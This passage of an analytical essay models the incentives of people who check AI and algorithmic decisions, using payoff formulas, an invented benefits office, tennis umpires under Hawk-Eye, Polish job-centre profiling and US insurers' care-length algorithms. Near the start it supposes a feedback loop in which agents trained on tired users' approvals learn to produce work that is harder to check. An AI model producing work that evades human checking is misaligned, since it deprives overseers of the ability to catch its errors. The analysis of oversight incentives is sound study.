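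Mitchell and colleagues also describe what they call a potential feedback loop. If tired users approve confident summaries, and developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is harder to check. Each step is plausible, but they offer no measurements of the loop.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. This explains why adaptation might be harder, but it doesn't show that it won't happen. Dissanayake's programmers did better in their later tasks, after they had seen their results. None of these studies followed the same people for months to see how many of an agent's errors they caught. If overseers need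 feedback to improve, the caseworkers in the invented office are unlikely to do so, because they get almost none.

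## Modelling what checking costs and pays the individual

A caseworker in the invented benefits office gains very little from checking a file properly. The check usually changes nothing, and when it does change something, the claimant gets most of the benefit. But the caseworker has to spend time and attention on every file. An analyst who includes that effort in the model can predict when someone will accept a machine's answer despite knowing that their own would probably be better.

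### When accepting pays better than working

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who sees a machine's answer and either accepts it or works out their own. The person gains γ if the final answer is right and loses β if it is wrong. Working it out also costs effort, λ. If P_AI is the machine's chance of being right and P_H is the person's, the average payoffs are:

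Accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

Work it out: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Accepting is better by (P_AI − P_H)(γ + β) + λ. The person therefore accepts whenever this is zero or more, which means whenever:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose γ and β are both 1 and λ is 0.4. Someone who is right 95% of the time when working out the answer will accept any machine that is right at least 75% of the time, because 0.95 − 0.4/2 = 0.75. If the machine is right 80% of the time, the expected payoff is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for accepting its answer and 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.4 = 0.5 for working it out. The person therefore accepts, and accuracy falls from 95% to 80%.

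This person knows exactly how good the machine is, so teaching them about its weaknesses would not help. A better screen might help by reducing λ. Higher stakes would reduce the distortion but never eliminate it. Even if γ and β were both 10, the person would accept a machine that was right 93% of the time.

Holstein and colleagues treat any accuracy lost because people save effort as a misalignment, though they concede that workers may reasonably want to save effort when little is at stake. In the example, the extra 15 percentage points of accuracy are worth 0.3 to the person and take effort valued at 0.4, so accepting is sensible if nobody else is affected. But if a mistake also causes a family to lose nine units, the extra accuracy is worth 1.65 in total. The person still gains by accepting, but the family loses more than the person gains.

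### A bonus for independent work

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, θ, for people who work out the answer themselves and get it right. On average the bonus pays P_H × θ, which exactly covers the effort when:

θ = λ/P_H

Here the bonus is 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42. With it, working out the answer pays 0.9, while accepting the machine's answer still pays 0.6. The person then accepts only if the machine is right at least 95% of the time, which is the best rule for accuracy. Someone who is right half the time would need a bonus of 0.8, because they would collect it only half as often as someone who is always right.

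The formula leaves out a third option, which is to claim to have worked out the answer and then copy the machine's. If copying takes no effort, this pays 0.8 × 1.42 − 0.2, or about 0.94, compared with 0.90 for honest work. Honest work would pay more only if the bonus exceeded 0.67, but a bonus that large would also encourage people to work out answers that a better machine had already given them.

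### Three payment schemes

Holstein and colleagues tested the bonus on 180 people recruited online. Each had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The screen showed an AI model's answer, its confidence and any bonus on offer. People could accept the answer or choose a category themselves on another screen, which didn't show the model's answer. The model was more accurate than people on ten of the images, less accurate on ten, and about equally accurate on the other ten.

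Sixty people worked under each payment scheme, and all three schemes paid at most £1.80:

- **Standard pay:** 6p for each right answer.
- **Fixed bonus:** 3p for each right answer, and another 3p if the person had chosen to solve it.
- **Targeted bonus:** 3p for each right answer, and another 6p for solving it, but only on images where the AI model's confidence was low.

| Result | Standard pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
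|---|---|---|---|
| Images completed, of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI model's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI model was better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy where people were better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance, but only the targeted bonus was associated with higher overall accuracy. The targeted bonus also increased mental workload, which accounted for about a quarter of the drop in the number of images completed.

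The fixed bonus led to gaming because it paid people to choose "solve" even when they already agreed with the AI model. One participant wrote that they would tend to solve a task for the bonus even if the recommendation was correct. On images where the AI model was better, people with the fixed bonus accepted its answer only 30% of the time, compared with 73% under standard pay, yet they got slightly more of these images right. Copying the AI model's answer would explain this. But the 45.4% doesn't measure only copying, because someone who honestly solves an image and agrees with the AI model leaves the same record. The bonus also led people to solve more of the easy images, where honest agreement is most likely.

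The evidence that bonuses change accuracy is much weaker than the evidence that they change acceptance. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. With two groups of 60, a difference that small would normally give a t statistic of about 0.5, which is well within chance. Holstein and colleagues report 5.04, probably because their weighting method in effect counted each participant many times. By the normal calculation, the fall in acceptance is far too large to be chance, but the gain on images where people were better (0.25 standard deviations) could be chance.

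They also argue that the targeted bonus worked by directing effort, because accuracy rose significantly only on images that carried a bonus. But accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points on those images and by 1.0 on the others, which is almost no difference. The experiment therefore shows that small payments can change how often people rely on a machine, but not whether targeting those payments improves decisions.

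### Mistakes made against advice

A mistake can bring regret and scrutiny as well as financial loss. A doctor who skips a test and misses a disease may feel worse, and face more questions, if a computer had recommended the test. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) adds this to a model of advice by giving the decision-maker an extra loss, Δ, for a mistake that went against the recommendation. Δ could represent an audit or public criticism. It could also come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, if people treat the recommended action as their starting point.

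Their main example is a judge who decides whether to jail a defendant before trial. Let J be the cost of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and R the cost of releasing someone who goes on to offend or fails to appear. Without advice, the judge releases the defendant if the risk of trouble is at most J/(J + R). If the algorithm recommends jail, the limit becomes:

J/(J + R + Δ)

If J is 1 and R is 3, the judge releases anyone whose risk is 25% or less. If Δ is 2, the limit under a jail recommendation falls to about 17%, so the judge will now jail a defendant with a 20% risk. That 20% already takes into account everything the judge learned from the recommendation, so the change comes entirely from fear of blame if a release goes wrong.

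The same extra loss would make caseworkers in the invented office overturn fewer proposals. Suppose, as before, that their sensitivity is 1.5 and a miss is 49 times as bad as a wrong objection. Their best cut-off is then 0.75, at which they catch 77% of wrong decisions and overturn 222 right ones a day. If going against the AI system makes a wrong objection feel four times as bad, the best cut-off for them rises to 1.67. They then catch 43% of wrong decisions and overturn 46 right ones a day, even though they read every file.

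McLaughlin and Spiess prove that stronger fear of this kind leads people to follow recommendations more often and makes their decisions worse on average. In some cases, people would decide better with no advice. This can't happen to someone who uses the advice only as information, because correctly interpreted information never makes decisions worse on average.

They suggest that a designer should make the more intimidating recommendation less often. The algorithm could also give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. The judge would then know that the case is close and would have no recommendation to go against. In the office, the AI system could gather the documents for the least certain claims and leave the decision blank, although caseworkers would probably need more than 90 seconds for each of those claims.

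These results come from a mathematical model in which the decision-maker knows exactly how informative the advice is. Some outside evidence supports the mechanism, including a natural experiment by Albright in American bail courts. Albright separated the effect of a recommendation from that of the risk information behind it, and found that a lenient recommendation made judges more willing to be lenient, apparently because it protected them from blame.

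### Tennis umpires under review

Professional tennis provides field evidence of how people respond when a machine can publicly overrule them. Hawk-Eye is a camera system that estimates where a ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm. From 2006, players at many top tournaments could challenge an umpire's call, and a large screen showed the result to the whole stadium. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared umpires' calls before and after this change, using Hawk-Eye measurements from 698 men's singles matches. Of these, 109 came from tournaments without review, where Hawk-Eye was already recording for television.

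Umpires had got 13.9% of calls wrong when the ball landed within 100 mm of a line. With review, that fell by about 1.1 percentage points, a drop that could be chance once the analysis takes account of differences between points and matches. The kinds of error changed more:

| Where the ball landed | Mistake | Change with review |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | Calling it in | Up 8.6 percentage points |
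| Up to 20 mm inside the line | Calling it out | Down 4.1 percentage points |
| 20 to 40 mm inside the line | Calling it out | Down 7.7 percentage points |

For balls within 20 mm of the line on either side, the share that umpires called in rose from 42.8% to 49%. Umpires did not get better at seeing these balls, so in signal detection terms their cut-off moved while their sensitivity stayed about the same.

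The likely reason is that a wrong "out" call became more embarrassing than a wrong "in" call. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was really out, the point goes to the challenger. An "out" call stops play, so if the ball was really in, the players cannot resume the point. The umpire has to decide whether to replay it or award it, and the decision often infuriates one of the players.

The evidence is weaker than the number of matches suggests, because only seven tournaments had no review. When Almog and colleagues allowed for similarity between calls at the same tournament, the rise in wrong "in" calls just outside the line was only borderline significant (p = 0.052). The gap between that rise and the average fall just inside the line was 14.5 percentage points (p = 0.034), but it shrank to 10.2 points (p = 0.15) when they used only events observed both with and without review.

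Umpires' behaviour within a match gives some further support. After a review reversed an "out" call, their later calls shifted towards "in" by 11.5 percentage points more than after a review upheld one. Reversing an "in" call seemed to shift later calls towards "out" by 6.7 points, though less reliably. Being corrected in public appears to affect umpires whichever way they erred.

Almog and colleagues also estimated the penalty to an umpire of being overruled, using a model in which umpires choose how closely to attend to the ball. They used calls from before the change to estimate how much effort accuracy took, then worked out how large the penalty for being overruled would have to be to explain the calls made afterwards. With the original penalty for a wrong "out" call set at 1, the penalty for one that Hawk-Eye overturned was 1.37. The penalty for an overturned "in" call did not change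 significantly.

The paper describes this as umpires caring 37% more about wrong "out" calls. But players challenged only about 45% of these mistakes, so the average increase across all of them is nearer 17%. The estimate also depends on the assumption that umpires found the balls equally hard to see in both periods, and a later revision of the paper omits the estimate.

The umpires' behaviour suggests that reviewing only one kind of mistake would be risky for the benefits office. It would be easiest to recheck the 60 or so proposals that caseworkers overturn each day, because there are far fewer of them than approvals. But a caseworker who expects questions about every objection and none about approvals will probably object less. The comparison is limited because Hawk-Eye is almost always right, whereas a caseworker could reasonably dispute a senior colleague's opinion.

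### An inspection game for the benefits office

The model by Holstein and colleagues doesn't describe the office's checking very well, because the office needs caseworkers to compare each of the AI system's answers with the evidence, not to replace it with their own. The AI system is right 98% of the time, and a caseworker deciding alone would probably be right less often, so even with the perfect bonus, the model's rule would be to accept everything.

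An inspection game, a standard model of someone who may shirk and someone who may catch them, suits this better. In an example with invented figures, checking a file costs the caseworker one unit and catches 44% of wrong decisions, while approving it unread costs nothing and catches none. The manager audits some decisions, recognises every missed error in them, and penalises the caseworker for each.

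If the manager audits 10% of decisions, a check saves the caseworker from a penalty only if the proposal is wrong (2%), the check catches it (44%) and the manager would have audited that file (10%). The chance of all three is 0.02 × 0.44 × 0.10, or 0.00088. Checking is worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds 1/0.00088, or about 1,100 units. If a unit is the value of 90 seconds of the caseworker's time, the penalty for one missed error must exceed the value of about four days' work.

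Suppose that 5% of the files are seeded errors, which the caseworker can't tell from real cases, and that the office scores all of them. The chance that a check prevents a penalty is then 0.05 × 0.44, or 0.022, so a penalty of about 45 units, a little over an hour's work, is enough to make checking worthwhile.

| Scheme | Chance that a check prevents a penalty | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Audit 10% of decisions | 0.088% | 1,136 units |
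| Audit every decision | 0.88% | 114 units |
| Seed 5% of files and score them all | 2.2% | 45 units |

Audits give operators little incentive to check because nearly all the files they cover were already correct. Even auditing every file would require a penalty more than twice as large as seeding errors does. More effective checking lowers the penalty needed under any scheme. If a clearer screen raised the catch rate to 80%, the penalty needed would fall to 625 units with 10% audits and to 25 units with seeded errors.

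Large, rare penalties also punish people for bad luck. A caseworker who checks all 250 of her files still misses 56% of the errors, so under the 10% audit she would lose four days' pay roughly every four days. Over 20 working days she could expect five or six penalties and a colleague who reads nothing could expect ten, but by chance she could easily receive more than the colleague. With seeded errors, she would miss about 140 in a month and the colleague about 250, a difference large enough to leave little doubt about which of them is reading the files.

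The office could pay 45 units for each seeded error caught instead of charging 45 for each one missed. The incentive would be the same, because it depends on the difference in payoff between catching an error and missing it. A diligent caseworker would catch five or six a day and earn about 250 units, enough to compensate for the effort of checking 250 files. The office would also have to penalise wrong objections. Otherwise, a caseworker could catch every seeded error by overturning every proposal without reading it.

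The manager's incentive to audit depends on how much the caseworkers check. Suppose an audit costs her 1.5 units and finding a missed error is worth 100. If caseworkers check everything, 1.12% of audits find an error, so the average audit returns only 1.12 units and she would rather stop. But once she stops, the caseworkers have no reason to check. If they check nothing, 2% of audits find an error, so the average audit returns 2 units and auditing is worthwhile again.

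In equilibrium, caseworkers check about 57% of files, because at that rate the manager gains exactly as much from an audit as it costs her. A harsher penalty doesn't change that share; it only lets her audit less often and still make checking worth the effort. She can do better by committing in advance to a fixed audit rate, or by having software score caseworkers on seeded errors, which costs so little that she would have no reason to stop.

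### Accountability, pride and habit

People check more than pay and penalties alone would explain, since with only those motives nobody in an office without audits would check anything. The tennis tour did not use Hawk-Eye results to assess umpires in the first couple of years, yet umpires changed their calls even though the results had no direct effect on their careers. In the experiment by Holstein and colleagues, people on standard pay earned nothing extra for solving an image themselves, but they did so about half the time. Where people were better than the AI model, they accepted its answer only 22% of the time.

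Accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's actions, is one possible motive. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* notes that accountability had reduced many biases in studies of judgement, but that researchers had not yet established whether it would do the same for people operating machines. Wilkins, in a university thesis, cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability can improve performance. The students who were accountable for their overall performance or for their accuracy showed less automation bias.

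The result was different for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because the experimenters could add little to the responsibility a professional pilot already feels. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. However, Mosier and colleagues found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, and some pilots may describe themselves as accountable because they check a lot.

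A model can include professional pride as a reward for careful work. Suppose a caseworker values her pride in a proper check at 1.2 units and the effort it takes at one unit. She will then check every file, even without audits. If the office introduces a bonus worth 0.5 units a check on average, and she starts to think of checking as piecework, her pride might fall to 0.4. Her total reward would then be 0.9, which is less than the effort, so the bonus would lead her to stop checking.

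It is unknown how often this happens to overseers. Holstein and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which money improved job performance on average, so payment doesn't generally backfire. They also cite research on online workers that found the effect of a reward on effort depended on how interesting people found the task. In other work they review, performance pay improved quality only on tasks where extra effort made a difference. For example, a bonus would not reduce errors that depend on a document the caseworker cannot open. People also judged more accurately when a payment came with a prompt to consider what their peers would answer.

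Holstein and colleagues mention a study in which working with AI often improved people's results but could also leave them less motivated by the work itself. If that is true of caseworkers, they may already take less pride in checking than they did when they decided claims themselves, and a bonus calculated from their old habits would be too small.

A conscientious person may also check less carefully if she expects someone else to correct her mistakes. Almog and colleagues cite evidence that inexperienced football referees treated real-time feedback as a safety net. A caseworker who checks mainly for the claimant's sake has less reason to check if she believes audits or appeals will correct any errors. The umpires' overall error rate did not rise, so embarrassment seems to have outweighed any such effect for them.

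Habit limits all of these models, because a caseworker approving her two-hundredth file of the day is probably not weighing costs and benefits. The umpires' shift towards calling balls in took more than a year to appear in full, even though each tournament's rules changed on the first day of review. An office that introduces a bonus or penalty should therefore not judge it by the first month's results.

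## Modelling the organisation's incentives and deliberate misconduct

So far, we have assumed that the manager of the invented benefits office sets targets and penalties because she wants correct decisions. But if her superiors judge her by the length of the queue, she may prefer fast approvals. An analyst who leaves her incentives out of the model will blame the caseworkers for doing what the office rewards.

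### What the employer sees and wants

A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) depends on another's work (the agent's), the two want different things, and the principal cannot see how hard the agent tries. For example, a manager sees at once that a caseworker has finished 250 files, but she hears of a missed error only if the claimant appeals. Even then, she can't tell whether the caseworker skipped the check or did it properly and still missed the error.

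Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a manager can measure one part of a job but not another, a bonus for the measurable part draws effort away from the rest. If she can measure only speed, a flat wage may produce better decisions than a bonus for speed.

The employer may also gain from the errors. Suppose every wrong decision underpays a family by £1,000, and caseworkers cost £20 an hour and catch 44% of wrong decisions. The day's 25 hours of checking cost £500 and correct about nine decisions, at £57 each. If nobody checked, perhaps one underpaid family in ten would appeal, at £200 in staff time per appeal. Each unchecked error would therefore cost the office £20 on average in appeals and save it £900 in benefits it never pays. An office that cared only about its own budget would stop checking, although each £57 correction is worth £1,000 to a family.

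The law can change this calculation by deciding who bears the burden of proof. *Proper incentives for proper IT security management* (Gonzalez and Trček, 2017) describes the introduction of cash machines as an example. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. A survey by the security researcher Ross Anderson found that banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security.

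The comparison is qualitative, and the countries differed in other ways. Gonzalez and Trček add a simulation, but because they built it to reproduce the pattern, it can't confirm the cause. Still, the case is a warning to any office that makes claimants prove a decision wrong, because such an office has little reason to check how often its decisions are wrong.

### When a better machine reduces effort

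Even an employer who wants good decisions can end up worse off by buying a better AI system. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an employer, a worker and an AI system choosing among several options. The worker's favourite option gives the employer a fraction α of the payoff from the employer's own favourite, and the employer's favourite gives the worker a fraction β of the payoff from the worker's own. Nobody knows at first which option is which, and choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing.

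The AI system identifies the options with probability E, at no further cost. The worker identifies them with probability e, which depends on effort. In the simplest version, effort costs the worker e²/2, and the worker values their favourite option at 1.

If the AI system has the final say, the worker's effort matters only when the AI system finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. The worker therefore chooses:

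e = 1 − E

Employer's payoff = E + (1 − E) × e × α

If the worker has the final say, effort replaces the AI system's choice with one that the worker likes better. The worker then tries harder, though still less than without the AI system:

e = 1 − βE

Employer's payoff = e × α + (1 − e) × E

The table uses invented values of 0.8 for α and 0.5 for β. A payoff of 100 means the employer always gets the best option.

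| AI system finds the answer | Worker's effort, AI decides | Employer's payoff, AI decides | Worker's effort, worker decides | Employer's payoff, worker decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no AI system) | 100% | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| 25% of the time | 75% | 70 | 88% | 73 |
| 50% | 50% | 70 | 75% | 72.5 |
| 75% | 25% | 80 | 63% | 78 |
| 90% | 10% | 91 | 55% | 84.5 |

An AI system that finds the answer half the time leaves this employer worse off than having none, because the worker's reduced effort loses more than the system adds. To be worth having, the system must succeed more than 75% of the time if it makes the decision, or more than 80% if the worker does.

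Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may deliberately choose a system less reliable than the best available ("unreliable AI"). If the worker has the final say, the employer may prefer a system whose suggestions the worker dislikes ("antagonistic AI"), because the worker will then make an effort to avoid them. They contrast these with "replacement AI", which is good enough to decide alone, and "augmentation AI", which helps a worker whose effort hardly changes.

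The result depends heavily on how well the worker does alone. In the table, a worker without the AI system finds the answer every time. If the reward were half as large, that worker would find the answer only half the time, and every improvement to an AI system in charge would help the employer. The result also disappears if the worker's favourite option is nearly worthless to the employer. Athey and colleagues offer no data on how strongly real workers respond, so the model shows that the problem is possible, but not how common it is.

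Unlike the AI system in the model, which visibly finds nothing when it fails, the invented office's AI system gives wrong answers that look right, so the caseworkers do not know which files need their effort. Its 98% success rate is also well past the range where a less accurate system would help, and lowering its accuracy on purpose would harm claimants. Seeded errors are a better way to keep caseworkers alert, since they make errors more common in the queue without putting any real claimant at risk.

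### The compliance budget

Employees limit the effort they put into following rules. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The decision depended mainly on the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for the employee, and on those the employee thought it had for the company. Beautement and colleagues suggest that a company should manage its employees' willingness to comply like a financial budget, because a rule achieves nothing once that willingness runs out. The slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security* add that the burden of compliance accumulates over tasks, and that the burden an employee perceives matters more than the burden an analyst could measure.

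Suppose the invented office adds a box to each file that the caseworker must tick to confirm she has read the documents. Ticking it takes two seconds, so 250 files use up more than eight of the 45 minutes that each caseworker has for breaks and calls. A caseworker whose patience has been used up by the box may stop locking her screen. An analyst who studies one rule at a time would not find the cause, because the rule about screens has not changed.

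Seventeen interviews can show that people think about compliance this way, but not how large anyone's budget is. A later study, *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), gives more evidence that unwillingness is not the usual problem. It analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. All of them knew they handled important information, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. These were volunteers describing their own conduct, so the figures are probably too high.

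When official rules got in the way of their work, some of these employees invented their own precautions, which security staff usually knew nothing about. Kirlappos and colleagues call this shadow security. A caseworker who cannot search old files, for example, might keep a private spreadsheet of employers whose payslips are often forged. The spreadsheet helps her catch errors, but it also puts claimants' details in an unprotected file. Deleting it would remove that risk, but she would still be unable to search old files.

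Kirlappos and colleagues distinguish between employees who do not know a rule, those who find it too burdensome to follow, and those who cannot follow it. Only the second group's non-compliance is a matter of incentives. A bigger penalty will not make the other two groups comply.

Compliance can also decline without any change in the rules. Gonzalez and Sawicka (2003), in *The Role of Learning and Risk Perception in Compliance*, explain that extra output brings an employee quick, visible results, while a precaution usually has no visible result. Skipping the precaution usually has none either, so people learn to skip it, as operators learn to stop checking a reliable machine. An accident or a near miss restores their caution only temporarily. A manager can learn the same false lesson. If she cuts the checking time and hears no complaints for a month, she may cut it again before the first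 appeals arrive.

### When ignoring advice is rational

Some rules deserve to lose the competition for people's time. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that computer users are right to reject much of the security advice they receive. In his model, advice is worth following only if:

Cost of following it < Δp × H

Here H is the harm to a victim and Δp is how much the advice reduces a user's chance of becoming one. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so even advice that stopped every attack would save users time only if following it took less than about one second a day.

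Herley applied this to phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into typing their passwords. He estimated that 0.37% of users fell for it each year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as much time as it was meant to save. Users had even less to gain financially, because banks usually refunded them. Herley also found no evidence that a browser's warning about a website's certificate had ever saved a user from harm.

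He complains that the people who write the advice treat users' time as free, not that the advice is useless. Strong passwords are better than weak ones, and he warns readers not to take the paper as encouragement to ignore security policies.

The calculation has a weakness when the harm comes from attackers. Herley treats present losses as the most that advice could save, but those losses would be higher if some people didn't already take care. If everyone stopped taking care, attackers would have more to gain and would probably attack more often.

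A more serious reply is that shortcuts at work often harm other people more than they help the person who takes them. Suppose a caseworker shares her password with a colleague, which saves her five minutes a week, or about four hours a year. If this raises the annual chance of a leak by one in 1,000, and each of 10,000 claimants would lose two hours to a leak, their expected loss is 20 hours a year. Sharing the password is rational for her, but it fails Herley's own test, which weighs harms and benefits across everyone affected, once the claimants are counted. His argument is therefore a good reason to drop rules that waste more time than they save, but it does not excuse a caseworker who approves files without reading them.

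### Job centre clerks in Poland

In 2014, Poland introduced a scoring system at its job centres, which operate in almost 350 towns and cities. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, explains that the computer used 24 items of information to put each unemployed person into one of three profiles, and that the profile determined what help the person could apply for. About two-thirds of people went into the second profile, which received the most resources. *Profiling the unemployed*, also by Niklas, reports that 33% of people were in the third profile, and *Changing social citizenship through information technology* says they were formally excluded from most employment programmes.

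Clerks could reject the computer's choice. Early statistics suggest that they did so in just under one case in 100.

As with the approval of permission prompts, this figure alone does not prove carelessness, because the computer might usually have been right. But in an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, so widespread agreement with the results is unlikely to explain the figure.

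AlgorithmWatch gives lack of time as the main reason. Clerks also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, which is the kind of incentive McLaughlin and Spiess modelled. Longer appointments would have produced more changes where time was the obstacle, but would have done little where clerks were afraid. A promise to protect any clerk who gave reasons might have done more in those cases. The published figures do not break down the 99% by reason.

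Lack of knowledge may also have contributed. Clerks had to match a person's account of the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 set answers, so the computer never received details that might have shown its result to be wrong. Lack of knowledge explains the computer's error better than it explains the silence of a clerk who had heard those details in the interview.

The ministry gave clerks formal authority to change the profile, but it also wanted job centres to decide in a more standardised way, so a clerk who often used that authority was working against one of the ministry's aims. As a result, the computer in effect made the decision in some offices, while in others its profile was one part of a wider assessment. Staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person expected. If they did this by choosing different answers during the interview, the computer would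 have produced the profile they wanted, and the change would not have been counted as an override.

Poland's audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018, the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system used. The government then chose to abolish the system by December 2019.

### Predicted care lengths at US insurers

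American health insurers can gain directly from refusing to cover a treatment, whereas the Polish ministry had no obvious financial interest in any one person's profile. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private companies a fixed amount to insure each older person, so a company keeps what it does not spend on care. Many treatments require prior authorisation, which means the insurer must approve them first.

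*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It focuses on post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for this care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process.

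Its subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to plan patients' care. In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the health news outlet STAT that the company had told case managers to keep nursing stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. Former employees said they could lose their jobs if they missed the target. The company has said that it uses the algorithm only as a guide and makes coverage decisions according to Medicare's criteria.

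Such a target would put strong pressure on case managers. In a hypothetical caseload of 50 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, a 1% margin allows ten extra days for the whole group. A case manager who lets two patients with complications each stay another week has to shorten other stays or miss the target. Better training in spotting wrong predictions would not help her, because she would still be penalised for acting on them.

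The reported 2023 target cannot explain a rise in refusals that began in 2020. Company documents are better evidence of incentives in that period. CVS calculated that refusing requests for inpatient facilities had saved it more than $660 million in 2018. When it tested a model designed to maximise approvals, it found that the model put profits at risk by approving too many cases that the company thought should be refused. In 2022, it gave low priority to a plan to reduce prior authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

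Time is hard to separate from incentives here, because the insurer decides how long a review takes. UnitedHealthcare's committee approved a tool after hearing that it cut the average review by six to ten minutes, though a doctor or nurse still had to verify the main evidence. If a reviewer then misses something for lack of time, her employer chose that time limit. The Polish clerks' lack of time looks more like ordinary scarcity, since job centres were short of resources before the computer arrived.

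Some evidence suggests that reviewers lacked knowledge. When UnitedHealthcare tested another model, reviews became faster and refusals rose. According to the meeting minutes, the extra refusals were based on evidence that the original reviewers had missed. Either the model corrected human errors, as this account implies, or reviewers learned from using it to look for reasons to refuse. Independent doctors could find out which by rechecking a sample of the new refusals. As for authority, Humana's policies appear to have given contractors more freedom to leave people out of decisions, and incentives or training for reviewers cannot help when nobody reviews the decision.

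The subcommittee's staff call the figures troubling whether software or human discretion produced them, and so concede that they have not shown which did. The refusal rates do not show how many refusals were wrong. The staff worked for the Democratic majority. They also cited Ross and Herman's earlier work at least ten times, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists, so the two investigations are not fully independent. CVS had the same financial incentive, but its refusal rate stayed fairly stable. It instead required authorisation for 57.5% more post-acute requests, while its membership grew by about 40%.

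The insurers' case shows that an analyst should also ask whether an overseer's employer wants errors caught. A Polish clerk who approved a wrong profile may have failed the ministry as well as the unemployed person, but an insurance reviewer who approves a wrong refusal may be doing what her employer wants. UnitedHealthcare set up a working group to explore whether software could predict which refusals patients would appeal. An insurer with that information could refuse care where an appeal was unlikely, and its own reviewers would be poor protection against this.

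### Blame for the nearest human

An approved decision is recorded under an employee's name, whatever the employer wanted. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the operator of an automated system often absorbs the blame for its failure, even if the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

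The Tempe crash largely fits Elish's account. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2023 the test driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly at fault, but Uber had designed the job and removed its safeguards, and Elish's point is that operators can bear a disproportionate share of the blame. Her cases show that this can happen, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often it does.

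Misplaced blame weakens two incentives in the model. If the office will blame a caseworker for any error she misses, however carefully she checked, she gains less from checking. And if only she is blamed, the manager has less reason to pay for longer checks or a better screen, much as the European banks had little reason to secure their cash machines.

### Bribery

A caseworker may also approve a wrong decision because someone has paid her to. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Jean Tirole (1986) modelled an organisation with a principal, an agent and a supervisor who sometimes finds evidence about the agent. The supervisor can hide this evidence but cannot forge it. If disclosure would harm the agent, the agent can bribe the supervisor to hide the evidence.

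In the invented office, the caseworker is the supervisor and the claimant is the agent. In simplified form, the office prevents the bribe if:

w + qF ≥ kG

G is what the claimant gains if the caseworker keeps quiet. A bribe of £1 is worth only £k to the caseworker, because she has to hide the money and cannot enforce the deal in court. She weighs the bribe against w, the office's reward for reporting the evidence, and the risk of being caught, where q is the chance that the office discovers a bribe and F is the penalty.

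Suppose a claimant has hidden a job, and the AI system proposes to pay him £3,000 too much. He would offer the caseworker a bribe of up to £3,000, which is worth £1,800 to her if k is 0.6. If the office has no chance of discovering the bribe, it has to pay her at least £1,800 for reporting the job, and keeps at most £1,200 of the £3,000 it saves. If it discovers one bribe in ten and the penalty is as bad for her as losing £10,000, the expected penalty is £1,000, so a reward of £800 is enough.

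The reward is poor value if most caseworkers are honest. Over 100 such cases with no chance of discovery, rewards would cost £180,000. If only 5% of caseworkers would take the bribe, paying no rewards would cost £15,000. Rewarding everyone is cheaper only if more than 60% of caseworkers are corrupt. This comparison assumes cases reach caseworkers at random. A fraud ring that can direct its claims to the one corrupt caseworker would cost the office far more.

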